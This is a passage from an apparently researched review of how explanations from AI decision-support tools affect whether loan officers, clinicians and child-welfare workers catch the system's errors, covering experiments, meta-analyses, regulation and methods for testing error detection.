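An explanation that makes people more willing to accept advice could help those who reject too much of it. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this by adjusting the explanation to each participant's trust. Participants were either members of the public answering science questions or doctors diagnosing from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, made a final decision and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

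The doctors' trust in the AI affected whether they then accepted its diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers then showed a supporting explanation only when a participant's trust was 4 or lower. Compared with showing no explanations, this reduced under-reliance at those moments by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and the AI. When a participant's trust was above 8, they instead showed a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons why the AI might be wrong. This reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. Final accuracy improved in both cases. When participants saw the explanations on every problem, the benefits were smaller or disappeared, and supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

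This is some of the better evidence for a remedy, because it includes doctors and distinguishes accepting a wrong conclusion from rejecting a correct one. But each group of doctors had only 20 people. Participants who saw a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so some of the benefit may have come from the delay.

A workplace system would also need to know how much each user trusts it. The researchers tried to estimate trust from participants' behavior, but could not do it accurately enough. Asking loan officers to rate their trust after every application would be tiresome, and those who wanted fewer interruptions would soon learn which rating reduced them. High trust could also be justified. If the system had been right about the last 200 applications, the useful warning would be about the old entry in the current one.

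To get officers to check a conclusion, a counter-explanation has to include something specific they can verify, such as a dated entry. A language model can always generate a statement like "the applicant's circumstances may have changed", and officers would quickly learn to ignore it.

### What the pooled results show

Single experiments disagree, so several researchers have combined them in meta-analyses. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies of tasks with right and wrong answers. The results are in standard deviations, which measure how much individual scores typically vary.

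| Comparison | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, using only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

An effect of 0.52 would move an average person from the middle of the unaided group to about its 70th percentile. An effect of 0.09 would move them only to about the 54th percentile of those who had AI advice alone. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the advice rather than the explanations. The studies with the weakest methods reported the largest gains from explanations (0.28), which suggests that even 0.09 may be too high.

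Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions (0.11), explanations based on similar cases (0.07) and counterfactuals (−0.02), so designers can't expect better decisions just from switching from one type to another. Haag suggests that results depend more on how well an explanation fits the task than on its type. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also emphasises that different tasks may need different kinds of support.

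These averages measure overall accuracy, which can stay almost unchanged while people catch fewer errors. This happened in He and colleagues' loan study, even though the conversation was built around users' own criteria.

An earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), covering 74 studies, used a stricter comparison, measuring a person and AI together against whichever did better alone. On average, the combination did worse. It tended to do better when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. Explanations made no difference.

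Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, reanalysed those 74 studies and found that only ten told participants the correct answer after each case. Without that feedback, participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. In studies with explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by an estimated 0.30, though the plausible range ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

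The difference between the two groups of studies is large, but feedback may not have caused it. No study in the set gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, and the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Srinivasan and Thomason gave participants feedback after every problem, which may be one reason the explanations worked.

Loan officers rarely get such feedback. They may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and they never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. But they can learn within a day whether a debt in the record was still open. The lender could log the answer each time an officer checks an old entry and show the running total beside the next such entry, for example "9 of the last 30 entries this old were out of date". Officers could then weigh a realistic error rate against the six minutes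 a phone call takes.

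## Fitting explanations into experts' daily work

A loan officer has other applicants waiting, is accountable for mistakes, and may have a manager who counts how often officers overrule the AI system. Few participants in experiments face all these pressures, and researchers usually show them everything relevant to the answer on the screen.

Some of the most detailed evidence from systems in daily use comes from American child-welfare agencies. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, workers decide whether to send an investigator. In several agencies, a statistical model gives them a score from 1 to 20, based mainly on the risk that the child will be removed from home within two years. The workers see the score without the reasons for it, so studies of these agencies show how experts check an unexplained conclusion, but not what an explanation would have added.

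### Twelve minutes for each report

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, transcribed 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports. Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, including about three on the family's history, four and a half on the new allegations and just under three on the first deliberation. The two clinicians whom Bergomi and colleagues timed took more than a minute to look at three explanations of one prediction. At that pace, a team could fit in one chart, but several would use up much of its time for deliberation.

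Some teams, chosen at random, looked up the score after this first discussion. If the score matched their decision, they moved on, and the researchers never saw a team question a matching score. If it didn't match, the team usually explained the difference away. Only two decisions changed because of a high score.

The teams often explained, correctly, that the score left out the new allegations. But they also expected parents' criminal records to raise it, although the model did not use those records. All the workers had had three hours of training, but some admitted they hadn't read the materials. A line under the score listing what the model used and left out would have corrected the mistake about criminal records, whether or not it changed any decisions.

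The screen showed the score and the percentage of children with that score who were likely to be removed from home, but the teams discussed only the score. They called middling scores, which did not point either way, "useless".

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced its Family Screening Tool in 2016. The county later found that a technical fault had set some of the model's inputs to zero, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores shown to workers with those the model should have produced.

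Workers did not follow the wrong scores blindly. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent around 30% of reports for investigation, but almost 60% if the fault had lowered the score. Their extra suspicion was often justified. Of the reports they investigated in that range, the agency accepted more than half of those with lowered scores for services, compared with 15% of the others.

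Workers did less well when the fault had raised the score. The tool flagged the highest-risk reports for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close one. Workers investigated 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those flagged by mistake. Some of the reports flagged by mistake may have deserved investigation anyway, because De-Arteaga and colleagues defined a mistake by what the model should have calculated, not by whether the child was safe. Even so, with a difference of only nine points, the workers' review gave modest protection against false alarms.

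The workers could still open the county's records, which contained the correct history. A worker who read them could reach a sensible decision without noticing that the score was wrong. The study therefore supports giving experts an independent source more than it shows that they can recognise a faulty score. The loan officer is worse off because the record itself contains the mistake, so the officer would have to check it with the applicant.

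De-Arteaga and colleagues could not tell whether an explanation would have helped. If workers had seen a list of inputs showing no earlier reports for a family they knew well, they might have noticed the fault. But they might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, describe an earlier study that supports this concern. Heatmaps improved radiologists' accuracy but made them less likely to overrule the system when it was wrong.

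### What workers knew that the model did not use

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County, and watched most of them at work, to find out how they reached their decisions. The workers relied heavily on details from phone calls. In one case they overrode a high score from the AI tool that seemed to come mainly from the father's history, because they knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another they investigated despite a low score, because a relative who worried them was visiting. They also discounted repeated reports by separated parents who were using the hotline against each other, since each new report could raise the score.

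Workers in the same county sometimes judged old information irrelevant. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes one who thought a prison term that had ended ten years earlier had no bearing on the present. The same researchers report that workers' decisions reduced the racial disparities that the tool's scores would have produced.

The county had told workers little about the model, fearing that they would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. So the workers experimented by running the score with and without a particular family member, much as a loan officer would use a what-if control, and by guessing scores before looking them up. They learned a good deal this way, but not reliably. Many thought that more people in a report always meant a higher score, when additional children lowered it. One supervisor saw a score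 fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change to the inputs.

A lender has the same reason to worry about manipulation, particularly if officers earn commission. Hiding the model's workings also makes honest mistakes harder to find. The lender could instead keep what-if changes separate from the applicant's record and require evidence, such as a closing statement for the car loan, before anyone alters the record.

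### Agreeing to avoid trouble

Some Allegheny workers followed scores they thought were wrong. An analytics team reviewed how often workers overrode mandatory investigations, and workers felt there was a limit, although nobody had told them of one. One said, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Overrides also required a written reason, which the designers meant to encourage reflection. Workers found writing the reason tedious, and some agreed with the score to avoid it.

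The form was also supposed to collect feedback on the model. Workers seldom got a useful reply, and some replies only told them why the score was right. Several gave up commenting. The caseworkers who had to visit the families could not see the score, and they complained to supervisors about investigations that seemed pointless.

Kawakami and colleagues cannot say how often this pressure changed a decision, but it makes any workplace measure of reliance harder to interpret. Some of the 66% of flagged reports that went to investigation may have gone there because staff feared an awkward meeting, and better explanations would not remove that fear.

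### A trial with hospital records

Scores can improve decisions even without reasons for each one. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in another Colorado county, covering 4,681 children over 17 months. Teams of about five workers could see the score for some families but not for others. The teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

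The researchers followed the children through the state's hospital records. Admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score, and a combined index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The index result is close to the usual significance threshold, and several of the index's components passed that threshold only when the analysis was limited to children reported in the first year. Still, this is one of very few studies of decision support to measure what happened to the people affected by the decisions.

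The overall rate of investigation stayed the same when teams had the score, and they did not simply investigate more high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills infer from the teams' notes that the score summarised the family's history and let workers pay more attention to recent changes. The workers knew that the model did not use the new allegation, and their training had included cases where the score should not decide the outcome. For example, a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would need an investigation whatever the score.

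These teams looked at the score before deliberating, while those in Douglas County looked afterwards and almost never changed their minds. The order may not explain this difference, because the counties, models and training also differed. The trial also did not compare showing the score alone with showing it alongside an explanation.

### Usage figures from hospitals

Hospitals could partly learn how explanations fit into daily work by logging who opens them and what they do next. Published studies rarely report this. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* (2026) reviewed 50 studies, of which 32 gave no information about adoption or how the system fitted into clinical work. In the six that reported usage, clinicians used the system in 45% to 89% of eligible cases. Four studies reported that clinicians overrode between 12% and 38% of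 alerts.

None of those figures shows whether anyone opened an explanation or whether the overridden alerts were wrong. Many clinicians may not have had an explanation to open. Haas and colleagues cite a survey of 40 healthcare and computing professionals in which only 27.5% received explanations from the AI systems they routinely used.

There is some evidence that placement in the workflow matters. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (2026), another review, found a clear difference between systems built into clinical routines and those that only issued alerts. In one study of a built-in system, prompts triggered by a model raised the share of documented conversations about serious illness from 3.4% to 13.5%. This large change in behaviour came from the prompt and its timing, so it provides little evidence about explanations.

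A useful log would record when the user opened each explanation, how long it stayed open, and whether this was before or after the decision. Opening a panel is weak evidence of reading it. Some participants in Spillner and colleagues' study spent under five seconds on the explanations.

### What clinicians say they need

Interviews can reveal needs that a log would miss. They show what experts think would help them, not whether it does.

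Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic while they tried a model on invented patient records. The model estimated which of four treatments, such as those for depression or panic disorder, suited a patient. The psychologists wanted to see its uncertainty, the evidence for and against each prediction, and scores in a format they already used. They described first making sense of the system, then weighing the risks, and then deciding when to rely on it. They would accept it for screening before a clinical interview, provided it flagged any risk of suicide. They wanted continuing data on how well it performed.

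Kelly and colleagues conducted their interviews over two days, so they could not watch trust develop over months. The workers in Allegheny County had used their tool for years. They believed they disagreed with it less often than before, partly because they had got used to it and partly because they had stopped expecting their objections to matter. A manager who saw only that overrides were falling could easily mistake this for growing trust.

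Time was a recurrent concern in *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* (2025), a review of qualitative studies. One junior physician said they could not look at 35 laboratory values without missing something. Clinicians liked timelines showing how a patient's condition had changed, but tended to reject early warnings that they could not yet confirm clinically.

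Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. They conclude that clinicians need a quick overview with further detail on request. They also describe plans to train cardiologists with an interactive tutorial, a printed guide and a self-assessment. Nobody had yet used the system with patients, so neither the layered display nor the training had been tested in a busy clinic.

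Training on the software may matter less than practice without it. Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, identify understanding of AI and previous experience with it as influences on trust, but trusting a tool doesn't make someone able to do the job without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that the Allegheny workers coped with wrong scores partly because they had learned to read the raw records before the tool was introduced. By the time Kawakami and colleagues visited, four of the nine call screeners had never done the job without it. A lender could have new officers decide some applications from the documents alone, and repeat the exercise occasionally.

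### Where the explanation appears and where objections go

The loan dashboard's default screen already shows the debts and their dates. The misunderstandings in Douglas County are a reason to add a short statement of what the model leaves out. Both belong on the screen where the loan officer records the decision, because an officer with a long queue may never open a separate one.

The interface also needs somewhere for the officer to record what the phone call revealed. A free-text box that feeds a monthly count of overrides would repeat Allegheny's problem. Different objections need different recipients:

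| The officer's objection | Who receives it | What the officer gets back |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant has paid off the car loan | Staff who maintain the record | A corrected entry and a new recommendation |
| The applicant starts a better-paid job next month | A colleague authorised to approve exceptions | A decision on this application |
| The 45% limit is too strict for people who pay no rent | The team that sets lending policy | The team's decision, with reasons |
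| The same inputs gave two different scores | The team that maintains the model | The cause and a list of other affected cases |

The first objection should stay attached to the entry so that the next officer doesn't repeat the call. The lender should also judge overrides by whether the officers' reasons proved correct, not by how many there are. This proposal draws on the complaints in Allegheny County, and no study has tested it.

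### US and EU rules on reviewable conclusions

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must be intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on it. It must also support the professional's decisions using medical information, and must not analyse medical images or certain kinds of signal. A radiology system that reads scans therefore can't qualify, however good its explanations are.

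The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The FDA asks for a plain-language account of the software's logic, the data behind it and the evidence that it works, and for relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unusual inputs. The revision also relaxed the agency's position on software that offers a single recommendation. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met.

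The exemption depends on what the software is intended to let physicians do. A manufacturer does not have to show that physicians actually review the basis for a recommendation, or that they reject wrong recommendations when they do. Software that does not qualify has to meet the rules for devices.

The European Union's AI Act covers more fields. It classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, apart from those that detect fraud, so it would apply to a European version of the loan system. Three of its articles bear on explanations:

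- Article 13 requires the provider to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and to supply instructions covering its accuracy and limitations.
- Article 14 requires human oversight. The people responsible must be able to interpret the output, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse it.
- Article 86 gives a person whom a decision seriously affects the right to a clear explanation from the organisation that made it. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

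An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Articles 13 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists by name, including credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. It belongs to a different chapter, with an original start date of 2 August 2026, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the amendment also postponed the rules for classifying them.

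Neither the American exemption nor these three articles requires a particular interface, such as a justification tree, a dashboard or a conversation, or specifies what users must be able to see without clicking. They set no minimum share of wrong conclusions that users must catch. Article 14 requires that a person can override the system, but does not specify who must read the person's reasons or reply to them.

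Article 86 could still help in the loan case, because the explanation goes to the applicant, who knows the car loan has ended. A letter giving the main reason as "repayments are 50% of income" might well satisfy the article, but the applicant would have to work out which debts the lender had counted. If the letter listed the three debts, the applicant could spot the mistake at once.

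## Testing whether users catch the system's errors

A lender could meet all of these rules without knowing whether its officers would find the paid-off car loan. To find out, it has to give officers some applications that the system gets wrong and count how many of the wrong recommendations they catch.

### Setting up the test

The cases should be past applications for which staff have since established the facts, for example by asking other lenders which debts were still open. Loan officers should judge them with their normal files, at about their normal pace, and with their normal ways of checking, such as phoning the applicant. If they have only a screen and the out-of-date record, they cannot discover that the applicant has paid off the car loan, and every interface will score zero. A colleague who knows the facts could answer the phone as the applicant.

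The lender prepares two versions of each application, one with an accurate record and one with a planted error. A computer picks at random which version each officer sees. Otherwise the errors might happen to fall in the hardest applications, and nobody could tell whether the wrong advice or the difficulty had caused the mistakes. The lender also divides the officers at random into four groups:

| Group | What officers see | What the group shows |
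|---|---|---|
| No advice | The application file | How many applications officers get wrong by themselves |
| Advice alone | The file and the recommendation | What the recommendation changes |
| Static explanation | The same, plus the reasons on a fixed page | What the reasons change |
| Interactive explanation | The same reasons, which officers can open, question or alter | What the interaction changes |

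The last two groups need the same information, including the date of each debt, so that any difference between them comes from the interaction.

Officers should decide both before and after seeing the advice, because RAIR and RSR require both answers. But answering first is also used to reduce over-reliance, so a test that always requires it may make an interface look safer than it will be in normal use. The lender could show some officers the advice immediately and compare how many wrong recommendations each group accepts.

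It also helps to ask why a user changed an answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some radiology residents changed a rating because the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI.

### Why predictions and ratings are poor substitutes

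Researchers have often used an easier test, in which participants see an explanation and predict what the system will decide. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) checked whether results from this proxy task carry over to real decisions.

The study used 24 photographs of meals and asked participants whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which was wrong a quarter of the time, gave two kinds of explanation. Inductive explanations showed four similar meals and left participants to draw their own conclusions. Deductive explanations listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, sometimes wrongly. In one case, it mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon.

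In one online experiment, participants knew the meals' true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the other, participants judged the meals themselves with the AI's help, while two comparison groups had either no AI or its recommendations without explanations. Participants who predicted the AI's answers trusted and preferred the inductive explanations. Those who made the decisions trusted and preferred the deductive ones, even though they recognised the AI's errors better with the inductive ones.

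Buçinca and colleagues had expected the two tasks to differ because a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, while someone making a decision can ignore it. They noticed a similar problem in a third study, where participants thought aloud while deciding, which may have made them try harder. Think-aloud sessions are good for finding confusing labels, but they probably overstate how much checking people do in their normal work.

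The experiments used a simulated AI and a simple task, so they do not show that inductive explanations are generally better. The objection to prediction tasks also applies to the loan case, where an officer who knows the 45% limit and sees repayments of 50% will correctly predict a refusal and then refuse the applicant.

Trust ratings can be misleading. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when explanations hid the bias than when they revealed it.

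### What researchers measure now

By April 2026, when Raees and Papangelis published their review of 22 studies, researchers who studied appropriate reliance usually recorded behaviour as well as opinions. In 20 of the studies, participants answered before and after seeing the AI's advice. Thirteen studies reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance. Seven used a simulated AI, and few followed people long enough to see their reliance change.

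The review also describes the dominance view, which only two of the 22 studies used. This approach evaluates whether the technology's influence on the final decision was beneficial or detrimental. Unlike RAIR and RSR, it covers cases where the user and the system both start out wrong, as the loan officer and the system probably do. The result is "beneficial under-reliance" if the officer then finds the paid-off loan, and "detrimental reliance" if the officer refuses the applicant.

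A lender should report results for cases where the system was right separately from cases where it was wrong, whichever measures it chooses. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points after incorrect feedback.

### Weighing caught errors against false alarms

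An interface that made officers query every recommendation would catch every error, but it would also waste a great deal of time. A test therefore needs two figures: the hit rate *H*, which is the share of wrong recommendations that officers query, and the false alarm rate *F*, the share of right recommendations that they query. Signal detection theory combines them into a measure of how well people tell the two apart:

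$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. A *d′* of 0 means that officers query right and wrong recommendations equally often. Suppose a test of two interfaces gives these results:

| | Errors caught | False alarms | Calculation | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface A | 80% | 30% | 0.842 − (−0.524) | 1.37 |
| Interface B | 60% | 10% | 0.253 − (−1.282) | 1.54 |

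Officers are better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones with B, but they catch more errors with A because they are more suspicious of every recommendation. If officers using B became suspicious enough to raise false alarms 30% of the time, the theory predicts that they would catch about 84% of errors, compared with 80% for A. Training might make them that suspicious, but helping officers tell right from wrong recommendations usually requires better information on the screen.

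The interface with the higher *d′* is not always the better choice, because the time taken by queries and missed errors also matters. Suppose the system is wrong about 10 applications in 100. Officers using A would catch eight errors and raise 27 false alarms, while those using B would catch six and raise nine. A therefore catches two more errors but requires 20 more queries. If each query takes a six-minute phone call and each missed error wastes 50 minutes, A saves 100 minutes but adds 120 minutes of calls. A becomes the better choice if a missed error wastes more than an hour.

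A simple accuracy score also depends on the share of errors in the test. If half the recommendations are wrong, officers handle 75% of them correctly with either interface. If only 10% are wrong, they handle 71% correctly with A and 87% with B. *d′* avoids this problem if officers behave the same way at both error rates, but they may not. It also assumes that the signs of right and wrong recommendations follow bell curves of the same width, so a report should give the hit and false alarm rates alongside it.

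### How many people a test needs

A test with too few people can easily miss a real improvement. Suppose the lender hopes to raise the share of errors caught from 73.5% to 85.6%, the verdict scores for plain text and graphs in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large at the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent judgements needed for each version is

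$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.735(1-0.735)+0.856(1-0.856)\,]}{(0.856-0.735)^2} \approx 170.$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The other terms describe how much the answers vary and how large the difference is.

Ten judgements by one officer are not independent, because a careful officer tends to be careful every time. If answers from the same person correlate at 0.1, the lender has to multiply the total by

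$$1 + (10-1)\times 0.1 = 1.9.$$

That makes 323 judgements per version, or about 33 people making ten each. All ten judgements must be of wrong recommendations, since only those show whether someone catches an error. If each officer sees ten applications and only three contain errors, the lender needs about 68 people per version. If each officer sees ten errors but the improvement to detect is half as large, it needs about 146.

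Few hospitals or lenders can spare as many experts as such a test needs. Having each person try both versions on different cases reduces the number needed, but someone who learns to check the dates in one version will probably keep checking them in the other. Adding cases also helps, and guards against results that depend on a few unusual applications.

A test can be large enough overall but have little data for the comparisons that matter. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports 360 readings by nine readers, more than the researchers calculated they needed. But the comparison of false alarms from the AI had only 30 readings per condition at each level of experience.

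### Planted errors in mammography

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experts notice wrong advice. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast findings, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. All ten suggestions in a training set were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

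| Radiologists | Average experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gives the years of experience. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Three features of the experiment are worth copying: the participants were professionals doing their own kind of work, the right answers were known, and a run of good advice gave the participants a reason to trust the system.

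The mammogram study had no group without advice, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Its results therefore do not show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own. The aneurysm study included readings without AI, and its results for experts were more reassuring. When the AI wrongly marked a harmless feature, the share of cases that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63.3% without AI to 23.3% with it. Among very experienced readers, the share was 63.3% both with and without AI.

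Dratsch and colleagues' interface also had a heatmap that could explain the suggestion. Screenshots in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* show it both on and off. But the experiment only compared correct suggestions with incorrect ones. It didn't compare readings with and without the heatmap, so it provides no evidence on whether the explanation helped.

Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*. Some radiologists saw only the AI's suggestions, others could also open a heatmap, and a third group could open both a heatmap and a list of case attributes, such as the shape and margin of a mass. In a second experiment, radiologists watched videos that praised AI, criticised it or did both. Across the two experiments, 92 radiologists tended to follow the suggestions whether they were right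 or wrong, and neither the explanations nor the videos did much to prevent this.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a more encouraging result from a later experiment led by Filippo Pesapane. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps, in sessions at least a month apart. The researchers moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the advice came first, the radiologists followed 36.1% of the altered recommendations without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. The heatmap session apparently came last for everyone, so practice with the system and the same mammograms may account for some of the drop.

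### When planted errors are too frequent or too easy

In all three mammography experiments, researchers made 27% to 30% of the AI's suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than a system in use would have. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, criticizes Dratsch and colleagues' experiment for this and adds that the readings had no consequences for patients. Noticing frequent errors may make people more careful than they would be at work, while knowing that no patient will suffer may make them less careful. The size of the effect in a test is therefore a poor estimate of its size in practice, though comparing two interfaces under the same conditions can still be useful.

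At a realistic error rate, such as 5%, each officer would have to judge 200 applications to see just ten errors. The lender could use a higher rate with most officers and a realistic one with a smaller group, then check whether the results differ.

Errors can also be too easy to spot. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues made six of their eight wrong suggestions off by one point on the scale and the other two off by two, because large errors are rarer in practice and might have made radiologists ignore the AI. Errors of a realistic size may still be unrealistic in other ways. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* acknowledges that false markings placed by hand may differ from a real system's mistakes in type and apparent confidence.

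Planting errors is harder when the system explains its conclusions, because the explanation has to fit the error. A real mistake would usually affect both the advice and the explanation. In Pesapane's experiment, the researchers altered a working model's recommendations. If the heatmaps still reflected the model's original reading, they may have contradicted the altered advice and made it easier to reject.

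The same thing would happen if the lender created an error by changing "approve" to "refuse" on the screen. The repayments would still be 39.6% of income, so an attentive officer would see the contradiction at once. It is better to put the error in the record and run the whole system. If the record still lists the paid-off car loan, the recommendation, the attribution and the counterfactual are all consistent, as they would be in daily use.

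A test should also include cases where the system misses something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers examined mammograms with and without AI. Of the cancers the AI had missed, readers found a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. For the lender, the equivalent would be an approval based on a record that omits a recent debt.

### A trial with the system's own mistakes

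Researchers can avoid inventing errors by using a real system on hard cases. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) did this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. In 140 of them, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses with short reasons, and questions to ask. In the other 120, the doctors worked alone, without reference materials.

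The doctors had to gather the evidence themselves, as they would in a clinic, and had no fixed page of facts to compare with the advice. With the assistant, at least one of their three suggested diagnoses was correct in an estimated 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it, a statistically significant difference. For the first diagnosis alone, the improvement was smaller and could have been due to chance.

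The assistant also ran when doctors couldn't see it, so the researchers could measure how often doctors agreed with it by coincidence. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%), compared with 19 of 47 (40.4%) for doctors who couldn't. Many of the 29 mistakes would probably have happened anyway, so counting them all as over-reliance could be misleading.

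After adjustment, the rate of shared mistakes was 17 percentage points higher with the assistant, but the plausible range ran from 2.7 points lower to 36.8 points higher (p = 0.09). By the sample-size formula above, detecting a difference of this size would take about 140 wrong suggestions in each group, even if judgements were independent. Needing so many wrong suggestions is the main drawback of waiting for a system to make its own mistakes.

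Afterwards, the doctors rated their satisfaction with the assistant at 4.46 out of 5 on average. The researchers could not have detected a possible problem from that score alone.

The trial has other limits. Cusacovich and colleagues chose difficult cases and ran the consultations in spring 2025 with language models that are now old. The paper lists Medsys AI, the assistant's maker, among its authors' affiliations. No group saw the suggestions without the reasons, so the results do not show what the explanations contributed. The doctors also gave no diagnosis before seeing the advice, so RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated.

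### Monitoring after release

A system can also fail in ways that no test covered. Sánchez describes a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they had no good way to notice the overall pattern of errors.

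Running a new system before its output affects decisions can reveal some of these problems. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial at 12 sites in which Google's mammography AI processed 9,266 cases without influencing care. The new data differed enough from the earlier data that the researchers had to reset the system's threshold.

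Once officers use the loan system, the lender needs to know how many wrong recommendations they accept. Sánchez proposes monitoring how often clinicians override a system and how well they perform without it, but says both measures still need validation. Override counts alone would miss the out-of-date record, because an officer who accepts the refusal doesn't record an override. Workers in Allegheny County also sometimes agreed with scores to avoid trouble.

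A random audit would be more informative. Each month, staff could pick 200 decisions, whether or not the officer had agreed with the system, and check the facts behind them with applicants and other lenders. If 5% of the recommendations were wrong, the audit would find about ten errors. If officers had caught six of them, the true share of errors they catch could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%, so staff could learn little about the interface from one month's figure. After a year at the same rate, the range would narrow to 51% to 68%.

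The lender could also have officers decide a small random share of applications before seeing the system's advice, and record what the system would have recommended. As in the Madrid trial, this would separate the mistakes officers copy from those they would have made anyway. Errors the audit finds can go into the next round of testing, and they will be more realistic than errors a designer invents.
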